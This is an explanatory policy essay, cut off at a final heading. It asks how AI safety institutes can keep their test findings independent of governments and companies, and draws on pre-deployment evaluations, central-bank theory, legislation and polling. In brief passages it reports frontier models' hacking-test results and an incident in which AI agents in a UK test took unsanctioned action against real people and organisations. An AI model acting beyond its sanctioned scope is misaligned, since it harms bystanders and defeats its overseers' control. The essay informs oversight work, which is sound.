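# Can AI safety institutes stay independent when populists distrust experts?

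## AI safety institutes, independence and populism

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States soon founded its own inside the Commerce Department. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Companies and politicians can both have reasons to dislike an institute's findings, and findings shaped to please either are of little use to anyone else. Staying independent is harder when the government of the day, or a large part of the public, distrusts experts in general.

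These are small organisations. The AI Security Institute, a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, counts just over 100 technical staff. Its work is broader than testing: the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of publications, includes studies of how chatbots persuade people, free software for other testers, and grants for outside researchers. But testing is the core of the job on both sides of the Atlantic. By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the measurement agency that houses the center.)

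### A pre-deployment test from access to report

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. The US and UK institutes documented one such test in detail in their joint report on o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

OpenAI gave both teams access for a limited period before that date. The teams first ran trial versions of their tests on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They found that the early o1 had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, so they rewrote prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. Some bugs remained when they ran the full set of tests, so they went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again. They reviewed the new results and wrote their report. OpenAI saw initial findings before it released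 the model, and the public got the report on 18 December, about two weeks after the release.

The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For hacking, the US team used 40 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player must exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. o1 had ten tries at each puzzle and solved 45% of them at least once, against 35% for the best comparison model. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read transcripts to judge how realistic the tasks were. The UK team used 47 puzzles, 32 of them privately developed. On those it rated as suitable for technical non-experts, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model 90%. Two competent teams had tested the same model, and it ranked first on the US puzzles but not on this part of the UK set. Choosing the tasks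 and deciding when a bug is fixed take a good deal of judgement, which leaves room for pressure.

The tests have become much harder since. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model from Anthropic. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the testers estimated would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the testers wrote that they could not say whether the model could break into a well-defended one. Results also do not carry over from one version of a model to the next. The institute later received a newer snapshot of the model, which also completed a second simulation that the earlier snapshot had failed to complete.

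Anthropic decided what to do with the model. It gave the model to several outside groups, including government bodies, and used their results in its own risk assessment. It then released the model only to a small number of partners, because of hacking abilities it had seen in its own testing.

A regulator can set a standard and punish a firm that misses it, whereas the AI institutes only test. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws a contrast with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data, and then prescribes national standards. The AI institutes do roughly the first half of that job, on models that companies hand over voluntarily. They don't certify anything either. The o1 report warned against reading its results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release, and the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons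 from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, called the science too young for certification. The institutes' findings instead inform other people's decisions. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists three uses for them: informing policy, supporting talks with national security partners, and helping companies decide how to deploy a model.

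A testing institute therefore has little to protect from political interference except its findings. Regulated firms notice when a government overrules their regulator, but if a government presses a testing institute to soften a paragraph in a report, nobody outside the institute may know.

### Five levers of control

Control of an institute comes in at least five parts, and different people can hold each of them.

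Whoever appoints and dismisses an institute's director can weaken its independence by choosing someone agreeable, without ever altering a report. A government can also transfer staff instead of dismissing them. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed news of a plan to transfer three senior officials out of the US center, which had already lost two directors that year.

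An AI safety institute's funding directly affects how accurate its tests are. The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reported. The UK institute let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt at its simulated attacks, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. A team that could pay for only a tenth as many tokens would have found the model less capable. A budget cut can therefore soften an institute's findings even if nobody asks it to change them.

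Elected leaders have their best claim to influence over what the institutes test, because deciding which dangers deserve public money is ordinary politics. In 2024 the UK institute focused on AI misuse in biology, chemistry and hacking, effects on society, AI systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. The US center renegotiated its older agreements with developers to fit directives from the commerce secretary, and its remit includes the state of international competition in AI.

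Their claim over what an institute publishes is much weaker. The US center stopped issuing its reports in 2026, while the UK institute continued. AI companies can also restrict publication. In answers printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers need its approval to publish results from the period before release. It also has the final say over its system cards, the documents it issues with new models. The UK institute has some protection because its staff write and approve a draft report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make, before they receive the model. They do this mainly to save time, but it also means that an official who later wants a gentler headline has to depart from an existing document.

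The last way to put pressure on an institute is to limit its access to models. Without access it can't test a model before deployment, and with partial access its findings are incomplete. The UK institute asks for a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, and enough time. Its quickest automated checks take one to two weeks, including review and reporting, and its most thorough tests take several weeks. Evaluators outside government often get less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how limited access, limited information and little time make their results less reliable. Companies are the first to control access, but a foreign government can also try to restrict it. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute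 tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted a US review of new American models before British testers saw them. By 12 October it had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

An institute can be independent in some respects and not in others. A minister could choose the director, set the budget and pick the topics, but still leave the testers free to decide what the results show and to publish them. This independence of findings is a more modest demand on a government than full autonomy.

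### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection a body has on paper, such as fixed terms, limits on dismissal and its own budget. Actual independence is how far it decides and publishes without political or company control in practice. Formal independence is far easier to measure. Requejo Domínguez, Croke and Wirtz (2026), in *COVID-19 kit distribution in six Latin American countries*, scored medicines regulators on three questions: whether the agency sits outside the health ministry, who appoints its head, and whether its budget is separate from the ministry's. Argentina's regulator got full marks. The AI institutes would fail the first question, since each sits inside a government department.

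A low score for formal independence doesn't determine how an institute behaves. In 2026 the UK institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October it published an investigation into what went wrong. A department that tightly controlled its testers would have had good reason to keep that quiet. This is only modest evidence of independence, because outsiders can't see what an institute chose not to publish. An institute can also be less independent in practice than its formal status suggests. ABC News describes the US center as an independent division of the Commerce Department, but says in the same article that its officials informally report to a White House office, an arrangement that required no change in statute.

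Greater independence from government can mean less independence from companies, and vice versa. A state laboratory answers to a minister but doesn't need a developer's money, while a private evaluator has no minister but may need the developer's cooperation for everything it does. Even a well-funded state body has to guard against the companies it examines. The UK institute, for example, wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, because a company that knew the questions could prepare its model for them.

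When these defences fail, a public body is captured, meaning that it serves the government of the day or the industry it examines instead of its mandate. Economists usually use the term for capture by industry, but an AI testing body can be captured by both at once. Some critics of the US arrangement fear that the White House will mute the center's findings to please technology companies.

### Populism, distrust and ordinary politics

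Requejo Domínguez and colleagues quote a definition of populism common among political scientists, in which society divides into "two homogeneous and antagonistic groups", the pure people and the corrupt elite. The elite can come to include scientists, and a leader then gains something by contradicting them. The same article lists short-term and simplistic policies as features of populism. That addition is best left out here because it makes populists wrong by definition, and whether their complaints about experts have merit is part of the dispute.

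People can distrust experts without being populists. A person may doubt that AI testers know what they are doing (the testers themselves call their science young) without having any theory about elites. Distrust of AI companies is different from both populism and distrust of experts, and may even help an institute. Someone who thinks technology firms serve only themselves has a good reason to want a strong public tester, unless they suspect that the firms control it.

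Much of the conflict over AI safety institutes is ordinary disagreement about policy, such as how much to spend, which risks to prioritize, and how close the testers should be to the president. Some people argue that moving the US center closer to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. They may be wrong, but their argument is not populist. Civil servants in a democracy ultimately answer to elected leaders, and it is normal for a new government to change an institute's priorities. Interference is populist when a leader justifies it by portraying experts as a self-serving class opposed to the people.

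Political interference can do just as much damage without populism. Requejo Domínguez and colleagues asked why some governments handed out COVID-19 kits containing ivermectin, a drug that international scientific authorities advised against using outside clinical trials. Populist leaders were more likely to favour the kits, and autonomous medicines regulators seemed to restrain them. But countries with non-populist leaders and weak regulators also tended to distribute the kits if powerful politicians wanted them. The researchers accept that a study of six countries can't establish cause, but their result suggests that the protections regulators need against populists may be largely the same as those they need against other politicians.

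### The central-bank comparison and four answers

Most arguments about protecting experts from politics eventually turn to central banks. Unelected specialists run these technical bodies, and their decisions can hurt a government just before an election, yet many countries have given them legal protection from ministers, often in the 1990s. Researchers therefore have decades of experience to study across dozens of countries, some with populist governments, and they have scored the laws in enough detail to compare them with what happened afterwards. It is hard to think of another kind of expert body with such a long record. The comparison is limited, however, because a central bank sets interest rates on its own authority and usually covers its costs from its own income. A testing institute has no comparable authority, depends on others for its budget, and can't start a pre-deployment test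 until a company hands over a model.

There are four main proposals for protecting the independence of an institute's findings. The first is to write fixed terms, limits on dismissal and a secure budget into law, which would make interference illegal, or at least slow and visible. The second is to rely on reputation, on the view that a body is hard to attack, whatever its legal protections, when the public, companies and foreign governments depend on its work. The third is to keep elected leaders in charge. Its supporters argue that experts who answer to nobody lack a mandate and give populists a fair complaint. The fourth is to spread testing among many outside evaluators so that no single government or company could silence them all.

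## The case for writing independence into law

The argument for protecting AI testers by law applies even to a government that sincerely wants accurate tests. It comes from economics, where Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set it out in 1977. A plan that looks best to a government when it is announced may no longer look best when the time comes to act, and people who foresee this will not believe the announcement. Economists call this time inconsistency. One way to avoid it is for the government to give up in advance the power to go back on its word.

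### Why sincere promises fail

In 1983 Robert Barro and David Gordon put the idea into a simple model of inflation. Firms and workers agree on wages for the coming year, using the inflation they expect, πᵉ. The government then chooses actual inflation, π. Inflation does harm, and the harm rises with its square. But if inflation turns out higher than expected, labour becomes cheap for a while, so firms hire more people and output rises. A simple version of the government's loss, which it wants to keep as small as possible, is

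L = ½π² − λ(π − πᵉ)

where λ is the value the government puts on the extra output from a surprise.

Suppose the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. Wages are now fixed, and πᵉ is 0. As inflation rises, the harm grows at the rate π and the benefit at the constant rate λ, so the government gains by raising inflation until π = λ. Its loss is then ½λ² − λ², or −½λ², which is lower than the zero loss from keeping its promise. But firms and workers can do the same calculation, so they expect inflation of λ from the start, and the government delivers it. Without a surprise, output doesn't rise, and the loss is ½λ². If λ is 6, the country has 6% inflation and a loss of 18.

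As a remedy, Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government hand the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. If the banker puts an extra weight w on the harm from inflation, the first term of the loss becomes ½(1 + w)π², and the banker chooses π = λ/(1 + w). With λ still at 6, a banker with w = 1 chooses 3% inflation, which cuts the government's own loss from 18 to 4.5. A banker with w = 2 chooses 2%, which cuts it to 2. Output is no lower, because expected inflation falls too. In this simplified model, a stricter banker is always better. Rogoff's full model includes recessions and other shocks, to which a very strict banker responds too little, so the best w is positive but finite.

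Delegation works only if the government can't overrule or dismiss the banker once wages are fixed, so its supporters want the banker's independence written into law. A government can also bind itself with a rule. In *Simple monetary rules*, Taylor (2021) defends his own, the best-known one, which sets the interest rate based on inflation and the gap between actual and potential output. He argues that a rule makes policymakers less likely to change course after the private sector has acted. He also thinks a rule withstands political pressure better, because politicians who see central bankers making ad hoc decisions may feel entitled to make some themselves.

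### The same temptation in testing

A government that sets up a testing institute has good reason to promise that it will publish every failed test. The promise makes clean reports valuable, because companies can show them to customers, and hospitals or banks can rely on them when choosing a model. But the government's incentives change if a model fails and belongs to a company it favours, perhaps because the company is building data centers in a contested region. Publishing the result would hurt the company immediately, while withholding it seems harmless because customers have already decided how far to trust the institute. The government then prefers to withhold the result, even if its promise was sincere.

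Customers who expect this will discount all clean reports, including honest ones. The favored company also loses, because its next model may pass fairly and get little credit. In Rogoff's terms, the government should choose a director who cares more about accurate reports than the government does, and then make it hard to interfere with the director's work.

Suppose an institute tests 1,000 models, of which 200 are unsafe. Its tests catch 90% of the unsafe models and raise no false alarms, so 180 models fail and 820 pass, including 20 that are unsafe. If the institute publishes everything, a model with a clean report has a 2.4% chance (20 in 820) of being unsafe.

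Now suppose that officials report half of the failures as passes. Then 910 models get clean reports, and 110 of them are unsafe. The chance that a model with a clean report is unsafe rises to about 12%, five times what it was. The risk would be the same if an honest institute's tests caught only 45% of unsafe models, so hiding half the failures wastes half the value of the testing. Even if officials hide only one failure in ten, the risk nearly doubles, to 4.5%.

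Real institutes report scores and descriptions rather than a pass or fail, so officials are more likely to soften a headline than to report a false pass. They might also publish nothing. In the example, silence about the 90 failed models would reveal the failures if the institute published all its other results, because every missing report would mean an unsafe model. But if the institute also left half of its clean results unpublished, for innocent reasons such as a staff shortage, 500 models would have no report, and 100 of them would be unsafe. That is 20%, the same as for a model nobody has tested, so readers could learn nothing from a missing report. Irregular publication therefore helps anyone who wants to hide a failure. When the US center stopped publishing in 2026, outsiders could no longer notice when a report was missing.

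### Six legal tools

A director whose term is longer than that of the politician who appoints them doesn't have to please that politician to be reappointed. If several people share the decisions and their terms end in different years, one government can't replace them all at once. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve have 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years. Each AI institute has a single director, so the institutes would need restructuring to copy this. A law could create a board of, say, five members and give it the final decision on what the institute publishes.

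A long term does little to protect a director if a minister can end it early. Under a for-cause removal rule, an official may be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as neglect or misconduct. The rule protects more if a dismissed director can go to court, where the government would have to prove its reasons. The Supreme Court's removal rulings of June 2026 bear on whether the US Constitution still allows Congress to protect the head of a testing body in this way. A government can also weaken a director's control without dismissing anyone. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the US center, and that the three staff members due to move would report to them. A careful law would also cover transfers of senior staff and name the one person who may instruct the director.

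Legislators who set an institute's budget each year can cut it to punish an unwelcome report. They could instead fund the institute for five years at a time, or through a levy on large AI developers, set by a fixed formula so that no developer could threaten to stop paying. But the cost of thorough testing can rise quickly, so a five-year budget that looked generous in the first year might pay only for poor tests by the fourth.

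A duty to publish by a fixed date, perhaps 60 days after a test ends, is the closest equivalent to a monetary rule. If the institute stays silent past that date, it breaks the law, and anyone can see that it has. Taylor makes a related point about central bankers, who are hard to judge by results alone because monetary policy takes effect after a long and variable delay. A rule gives outsiders something they can check. Some findings would help attackers, so the law has to make an exception for them, but a broad exception for national security could cover every finding. It would be safer to let the institute withhold its methods but not its main result, and to require it to send the full report to a committee of legislators.

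These protections are of little use if a company can refuse to hand over a model. The UK institute asks companies for models without safeguards and for enough time to test them. A legal power to demand access would oblige companies to meet these requests and penalize them for refusing. This power would change an institute's role more than the other tools would, but it may also make companies less open with the institute.

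Restrictions on staff moving between the institute and AI companies protect it from industry influence. A tester who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason to go easy on its models. Federal Reserve governors may not work for a member bank for two years after leaving, unless they have served a full term. A strict bar would make AI testers harder to recruit, because the companies employ many of the people who know how to do the work. A milder rule could let former company staff join but bar them from working on their old employer's models for a time.

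### How indices score formal independence

Economists measure the legal independence of central banks by scoring the protections in their statutes. The index in Pokorný, Ruschka and Chytilová (2024), *Panel dataset on de jure central bank independence in 21 OECD countries*, has 14 questions in four groups, with each question worth between 0 and 1 point. Four of the questions concern the people in charge. These suit a testing body well enough if the question about whether a dismissal is unrelated to monetary policy is changed to whether it is unrelated to the body's findings. The head of the US center scores as follows.

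| Question | Answer worth a full point | Head of the US center | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the term? | Longer than the appointer's | No fixed term | 0 |
| Who appoints? | The body's own board | The Commerce Department alone | 0 |
| Who can dismiss? | Nobody | One executive body, at its discretion | ⅛ |
| Is another government post allowed? | Never | Yes; the acting head also runs NIST | 0 |

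The center scores a total of 0.125 out of four. The central banks in the dataset average 2.38 on the same questions, and the lowest score is 0.75. A fairly ordinary statute would raise the center's score to 3.375, close to the highest of any central bank in the dataset. An eight-year term and a complete ban on other government posts would each earn one point. Nomination by the president with confirmation by the Senate would earn half a point, and allowing dismissal only for reasons unrelated to findings, with a right to go to court, would earn 0.875.

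The overall scores depend heavily on how researchers weight the groups. Pokorný and colleagues offer a version with equal weights and another based on their own judgement, in which control of the budget counts for only 5%. That may be reasonable for central banks, but it would be far too low for an institute whose budget depends on an annual vote. Another of their groups, limits on lending to the government, has no counterpart in AI testing. Romelli (2022), in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, uses a broader index that covers 154 countries and has 42 criteria, including duties to report and disclose. He also notes that 40% of the criteria in one of the two most common older indices are missing from the other.

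None of these indices can show whether a government respects the law. Researchers often measure actual independence by how frequently central bank governors leave. The US center does badly by that measure too. It lost two directors in 2026, one after only days in the job and the other after a few months, ABC News reported. But as Romelli points out, turnover counts ignore the reasons for a departure and everyone below the top. The case for legislation depends on evidence of how well high legal scores have protected central banks from hostile governments.

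### The bills in Congress

Several bills would write a US testing body into law, but none had been enacted by December 2026. Their sponsors argue mainly for continuity. At a House hearing covered by MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said it was unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should write the center into law. Lutnick reportedly invited him and one other White House official to co-manage it.

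Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, has advanced furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. The commerce secretary would appoint a qualified director, but the bill sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, and the director would still score one-eighth of a point.

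The bill does protect findings to some extent. The director, not the secretary, would decide whether to publish an evaluation, and publications would normally go through the review procedures that NIST's laboratories already use. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council. But publication is optional and has no deadline, and companies would still submit their models voluntarily. Anything a company provides would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release it. A developer might argue that this covers the results of testing its model, which would let it veto an unfavorable report.

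The bill also doesn't guarantee funding. It authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 specially recruited technical experts. The whole section would expire five years after enactment.

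Earlier that month, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more generous plan in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorize $100 million a year for three years and let the center keep licensing fees from private verification organizations, ArcaMax reported. The fees would give the center some income that didn't depend on an annual vote, but the Commerce Department would again choose the director, and the center's authority would end after three years. The draft also tied the center to a much more contentious proposal, a three-year override of state AI laws, which Kelley (2026) describes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

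In July the same two sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules for developers and license private organizations to check them. The bill has detailed safeguards against industry influence. The licensed organizations would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of AI companies, and they could lose their licenses if they stopped being independent. The bill has no comparable safeguards against political influence on the under secretary, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the office in a single line of the definitions, without Senate confirmation, authorized funding or special hiring powers. The bill doesn't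 mention the existing center.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Even among the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) shares its name with a 2024 bill that would have given the original AI Safety Institute a statutory basis. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles in October that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

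### Where the comparison with inflation weakens

Statistics offices usually publish inflation figures every month, so a central bank that breaks its promise can't hide it for long. A suppressed test result may never become public, because the model might cause no visible harm, or harm that nobody traces to the missing report. Because suppression is hard to detect, governments are more tempted to try it, which strengthens the case for legal protection. But it also makes the law harder to enforce. A dismissed director can sue, but someone reading a softened report doesn't know there is anything to sue over.

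Secrecy also affects whether legislators act. Romelli found that countries tended to strengthen their central banks' independence after periods of high inflation, when voters could see what had gone wrong. A hidden test failure puts no public pressure on legislators, so they may have to act before a scandal or wait for an accident large enough to expose the failure.

A public register could close part of the gap. If an institute had to list each test when it began, outsiders could later see that a report was missing, even if they didn't know the result. US law already requires the sponsors of many drug trials to register them publicly and post results by a deadline. Many sponsors have been late, but outsiders can at least count the missing results. Registration would do less to prevent softened wording, so the institute would also need to record its draft conclusions before anyone outside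 the testing team saw them.

The comparison also assumes a government that wants to keep its promise and fears it will later be tempted to break it. A government that came to power by attacking experts may never have wanted honest tests. Legal protection is then a restraint that one majority places on the next, and the next majority can repeal it. Supporters reply that repeal requires votes and a public argument, while privately pressuring a director requires neither. This argument is strongest for a permanent statute. H.R. 9363 would expire after five years and the Great American AI Act's provisions for the center after three, so a hostile government might only have to wait for the protections to lapse.

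## The case for relying on reputation and public support

A hostile majority can repeal a statute, but it may choose not to if repeal would do it too much political harm. Some people would therefore protect AI safety institutes mainly through reputation. Governments have the legal power to wreck many respected public bodies but rarely use it, because companies, courts, doctors or voters would make them regret it. On this view, a well-drafted statute won't protect an institute that lacks this kind of support.

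How well a reputation protects an institute depends on how likely outsiders are to discover interference. Suppose that softening a report benefits a minister by B, that outsiders find out with probability p, and that exposure then harms the minister by C. A purely calculating minister will interfere if B is greater than p × C. If B is 10, C is 50 and outsiders discover one case in ten, the expected harm is only 5, so the minister interferes. The expected harm rises to about 17 if they discover one in three, which is enough to deter the minister. A better reputation raises C, but if p stays at one in ten, C would have to reach 100 to match the benefit.

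Investors can react to an attack on a central bank within hours. A testing institute has no similar group watching it, so it needs people who value its work and have some way to notice tampering.

### Carpenter's theory and the Food and Drug Administration

In two histories of American government, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) and *Reputation and Power* (2010), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter developed the best-known account of how agencies gain this kind of protection. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) applied the idea to public administration in general. In this account, an agency's reputation is what its audiences believe about its abilities, its intentions and what sets it apart from other bodies. An AI safety institute's audiences include ministers, legislators, developers, security agencies, foreign governments, other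 scientists and voters. They want different things, so a report that impresses one audience can infuriate another.

Carpenter distinguishes four kinds of reputation. A reputation for performance comes from getting results, such as finding a dangerous flaw before a model's release. A moral reputation depends on whether people think the agency is honest and protects them. A procedural reputation comes from following fair rules, such as giving every developer the same test and the same time to respond. A technical reputation depends on skill. An agency often has to give up some of one kind to gain another. When the UK institute disclosed that AI agents in its own hacking test had acted against real people, it probably looked less skilled but more honest.

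Carpenter's main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines may go on sale. It grew out of a small chemistry bureau in the Agriculture Department. From 1902 the bureau's chief, Harvey Wiley, fed borax and other preservatives to young volunteers, and newspapers called them the Poison Squad. Wiley used the publicity and an alliance with women's clubs to campaign for the food and drug law that Congress passed in 1906. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the agency's inspectors tracked down the remaining bottles. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

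The agency's most famous success came in the early 1960s, when Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, refused to clear the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug was already on sale in Europe, and its American distributor kept complaining. Doctors abroad then linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story in July 1962, President Kennedy gave her a medal, and by October Congress had required manufacturers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Carpenter argues that drug companies, doctors and foreign regulators came to defer to the FDA well beyond what the law required. Its reputation also left it open to criticism from people who wanted something else from it. In 1988 AIDS activists besieged its headquarters because its careful procedures kept experimental drugs from dying patients, and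 the agency later sped up access.

An AI safety institute would struggle to repeat this history. The 1938 law let Kelsey keep thalidomide off the market, but an institute that finds a dangerous model can only warn people. If the developer fixes the problem before release, the public may never hear of it. The FDA also took about 60 years and two disasters to build its reputation.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, is a less encouraging precedent. It produced about 750 studies in 23 years, and several European parliaments set up similar offices. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, promised to cut legislative spending, and closed the office in 1995, saving about $20 million a year. Its technical reputation was excellent, but mostly among scientists and committee staff. The AI institutes resemble it more than they resemble the FDA because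 they are small, cheap and advisory, and probably few voters could name them.

### How far explanation helps

Central banks have spent years trying to reach ordinary people as well as investors. *Central Bank Communication with the General Public* (Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on these efforts and finds "some promise" but many challenges. One of the largest experiments, by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022), randomly gave about 20,000 Americans different information about inflation. Telling people the Federal Reserve's inflation target changed their forecasts about as much as showing them its full policy statement. A newspaper article about the same policy meeting had half the effect. This is a problem for any technical body, because most people will hear about its work from the news.

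Presentation matters too. Bholat and colleagues (2019) found that people understood the Bank of England's message better from an illustrated summary than from its traditional one, and that relating the summary to everyday life further improved both understanding and trust.

Someone can understand an agency's work without caring whether it is independent, so experiments on support for independence are more relevant. *What People Believe about Monetary Finance* describes one in France, the Netherlands and Italy, in which researchers showed households a short video on public finance and a central bank's blog post about how it creates money. Support for central bank independence rose and stayed higher, even among people who knew little about economic policy. However, support also depended on prior beliefs and on contradictory information, which any institute under political attack would have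 to expect.

DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025) tested a different message in a US survey experiment, after registering their predictions in advance. They told some people that the president would gain influence over monetary policy if the central bank became less independent, and these people supported independence more. An AI safety institute could easily do something similar by explaining who would get to edit its reports if it lost its independence, instead of describing its methods.

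But public support for independence depends on who is president. One version of *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence* reports that people favor less independence when their own party holds the presidency and more when the other party does. So the voters who most want to protect an agency from the president are largely those who already oppose the president, and their anger adds little to C.

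Trust in official information follows the same pattern. Pollsters at AP-NORC (2026) asked 1,036 American adults whether they had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share who did fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats and rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans. Most of the agencies were the same in both years. A government institute may therefore lose half its supporters whenever the government changes, however good its work is.

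### How common and how stubborn is distrust of experts?

Outright hostility to scientists is less common than the political argument suggests. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found that average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. No country had low trust overall.

Still, a hostile minority can react badly to being told that experts agree. Eric Merkley (2020) studied anti-intellectualism, a general mistrust of experts, using a long-running national survey and his own sample of 3,600 Americans recruited online. People who scored high on it were more likely to reject scientific positions on climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation. When Merkley told these people that experts agreed on a question, they became more opposed to the experts' position. Populist rhetoric strengthened this reaction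 even when it didn't mention experts. His online sample was not representative of the country, so the experiment is better evidence that the backlash exists than of how common it is.

Messages about expert agreement seem to help slightly across the whole public. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2022) combined 43 experiments and found that such messages increased belief in the scientific facts by 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the public to about the 55th percentile. An institute that only announces its experts' verdict should expect gains of about this size, with some risk of a backlash among the people it most needs to win over.

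In a theoretical article, Niels Mede and Mike Schäfer (2020) describe science-related populism as a conflict between ordinary people and an academic elite over who decides what scientists study and whose knowledge counts as true. A testing institute can give way on the first by letting elected leaders or citizens choose which risks it examines. It can't let a vote decide whether a model completed a simulated attack, but it can show people how it reached its finding.

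### Whom Americans trust to test AI

In polls, more people want independent experts to test AI systems than want the government or companies to do it. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% of adults said independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The question did not define "independent experts." Some respondents may have pictured university scientists, and others might accept the staff of a government institute if they believed that ministers did not interfere with their work.

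Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports survey results by party. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, asked 2,036 people in August and September 2025 how much they trusted various groups to ensure that AI had proper guardrails. This is a broader question than who should run the tests.

| Trusted to ensure guardrails | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
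|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts | 56% | 56% | 59% | 48% |
| Technology companies developing AI | 50% | 55% | 50% | 41% |
| Federal government agencies | 42% | 50% | 40% | 33% |

Republicans and Democrats differ by only three points on independent experts but by ten on federal agencies. Elected officials in Washington scored lowest in the table, at 35%. In a second survey from early 2026, reported in Fathom's *AI Governance*, independent experts and non-profits again ranked ahead of companies, agencies and elected officials.

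Confidence in government regulation of AI has shifted with the presidency. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that Democrats had become the more skeptical party, with 74% having little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, compared with 61% of Republicans.

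Yet most people want the government to test AI even if they don't trust it much. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. After reading arguments for and against government safety testing, 59% supported it, including 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Voters also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. When the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, asked about safety testing by the White House, 79% of Kamala Harris voters supported it and 5% opposed it, whereas 28% of Democrats in the AIPI poll opposed government testing. Question wording probably accounts for much of that gap, so a campaign against the testers could presumably change some minds.

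Other answers suggest that many opinions aren't settled. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 adults conducted for the research organization RAND in spring 2025. When asked how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a score of at least 6 out of 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above".

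### Are populists angry at the testers or the companies?

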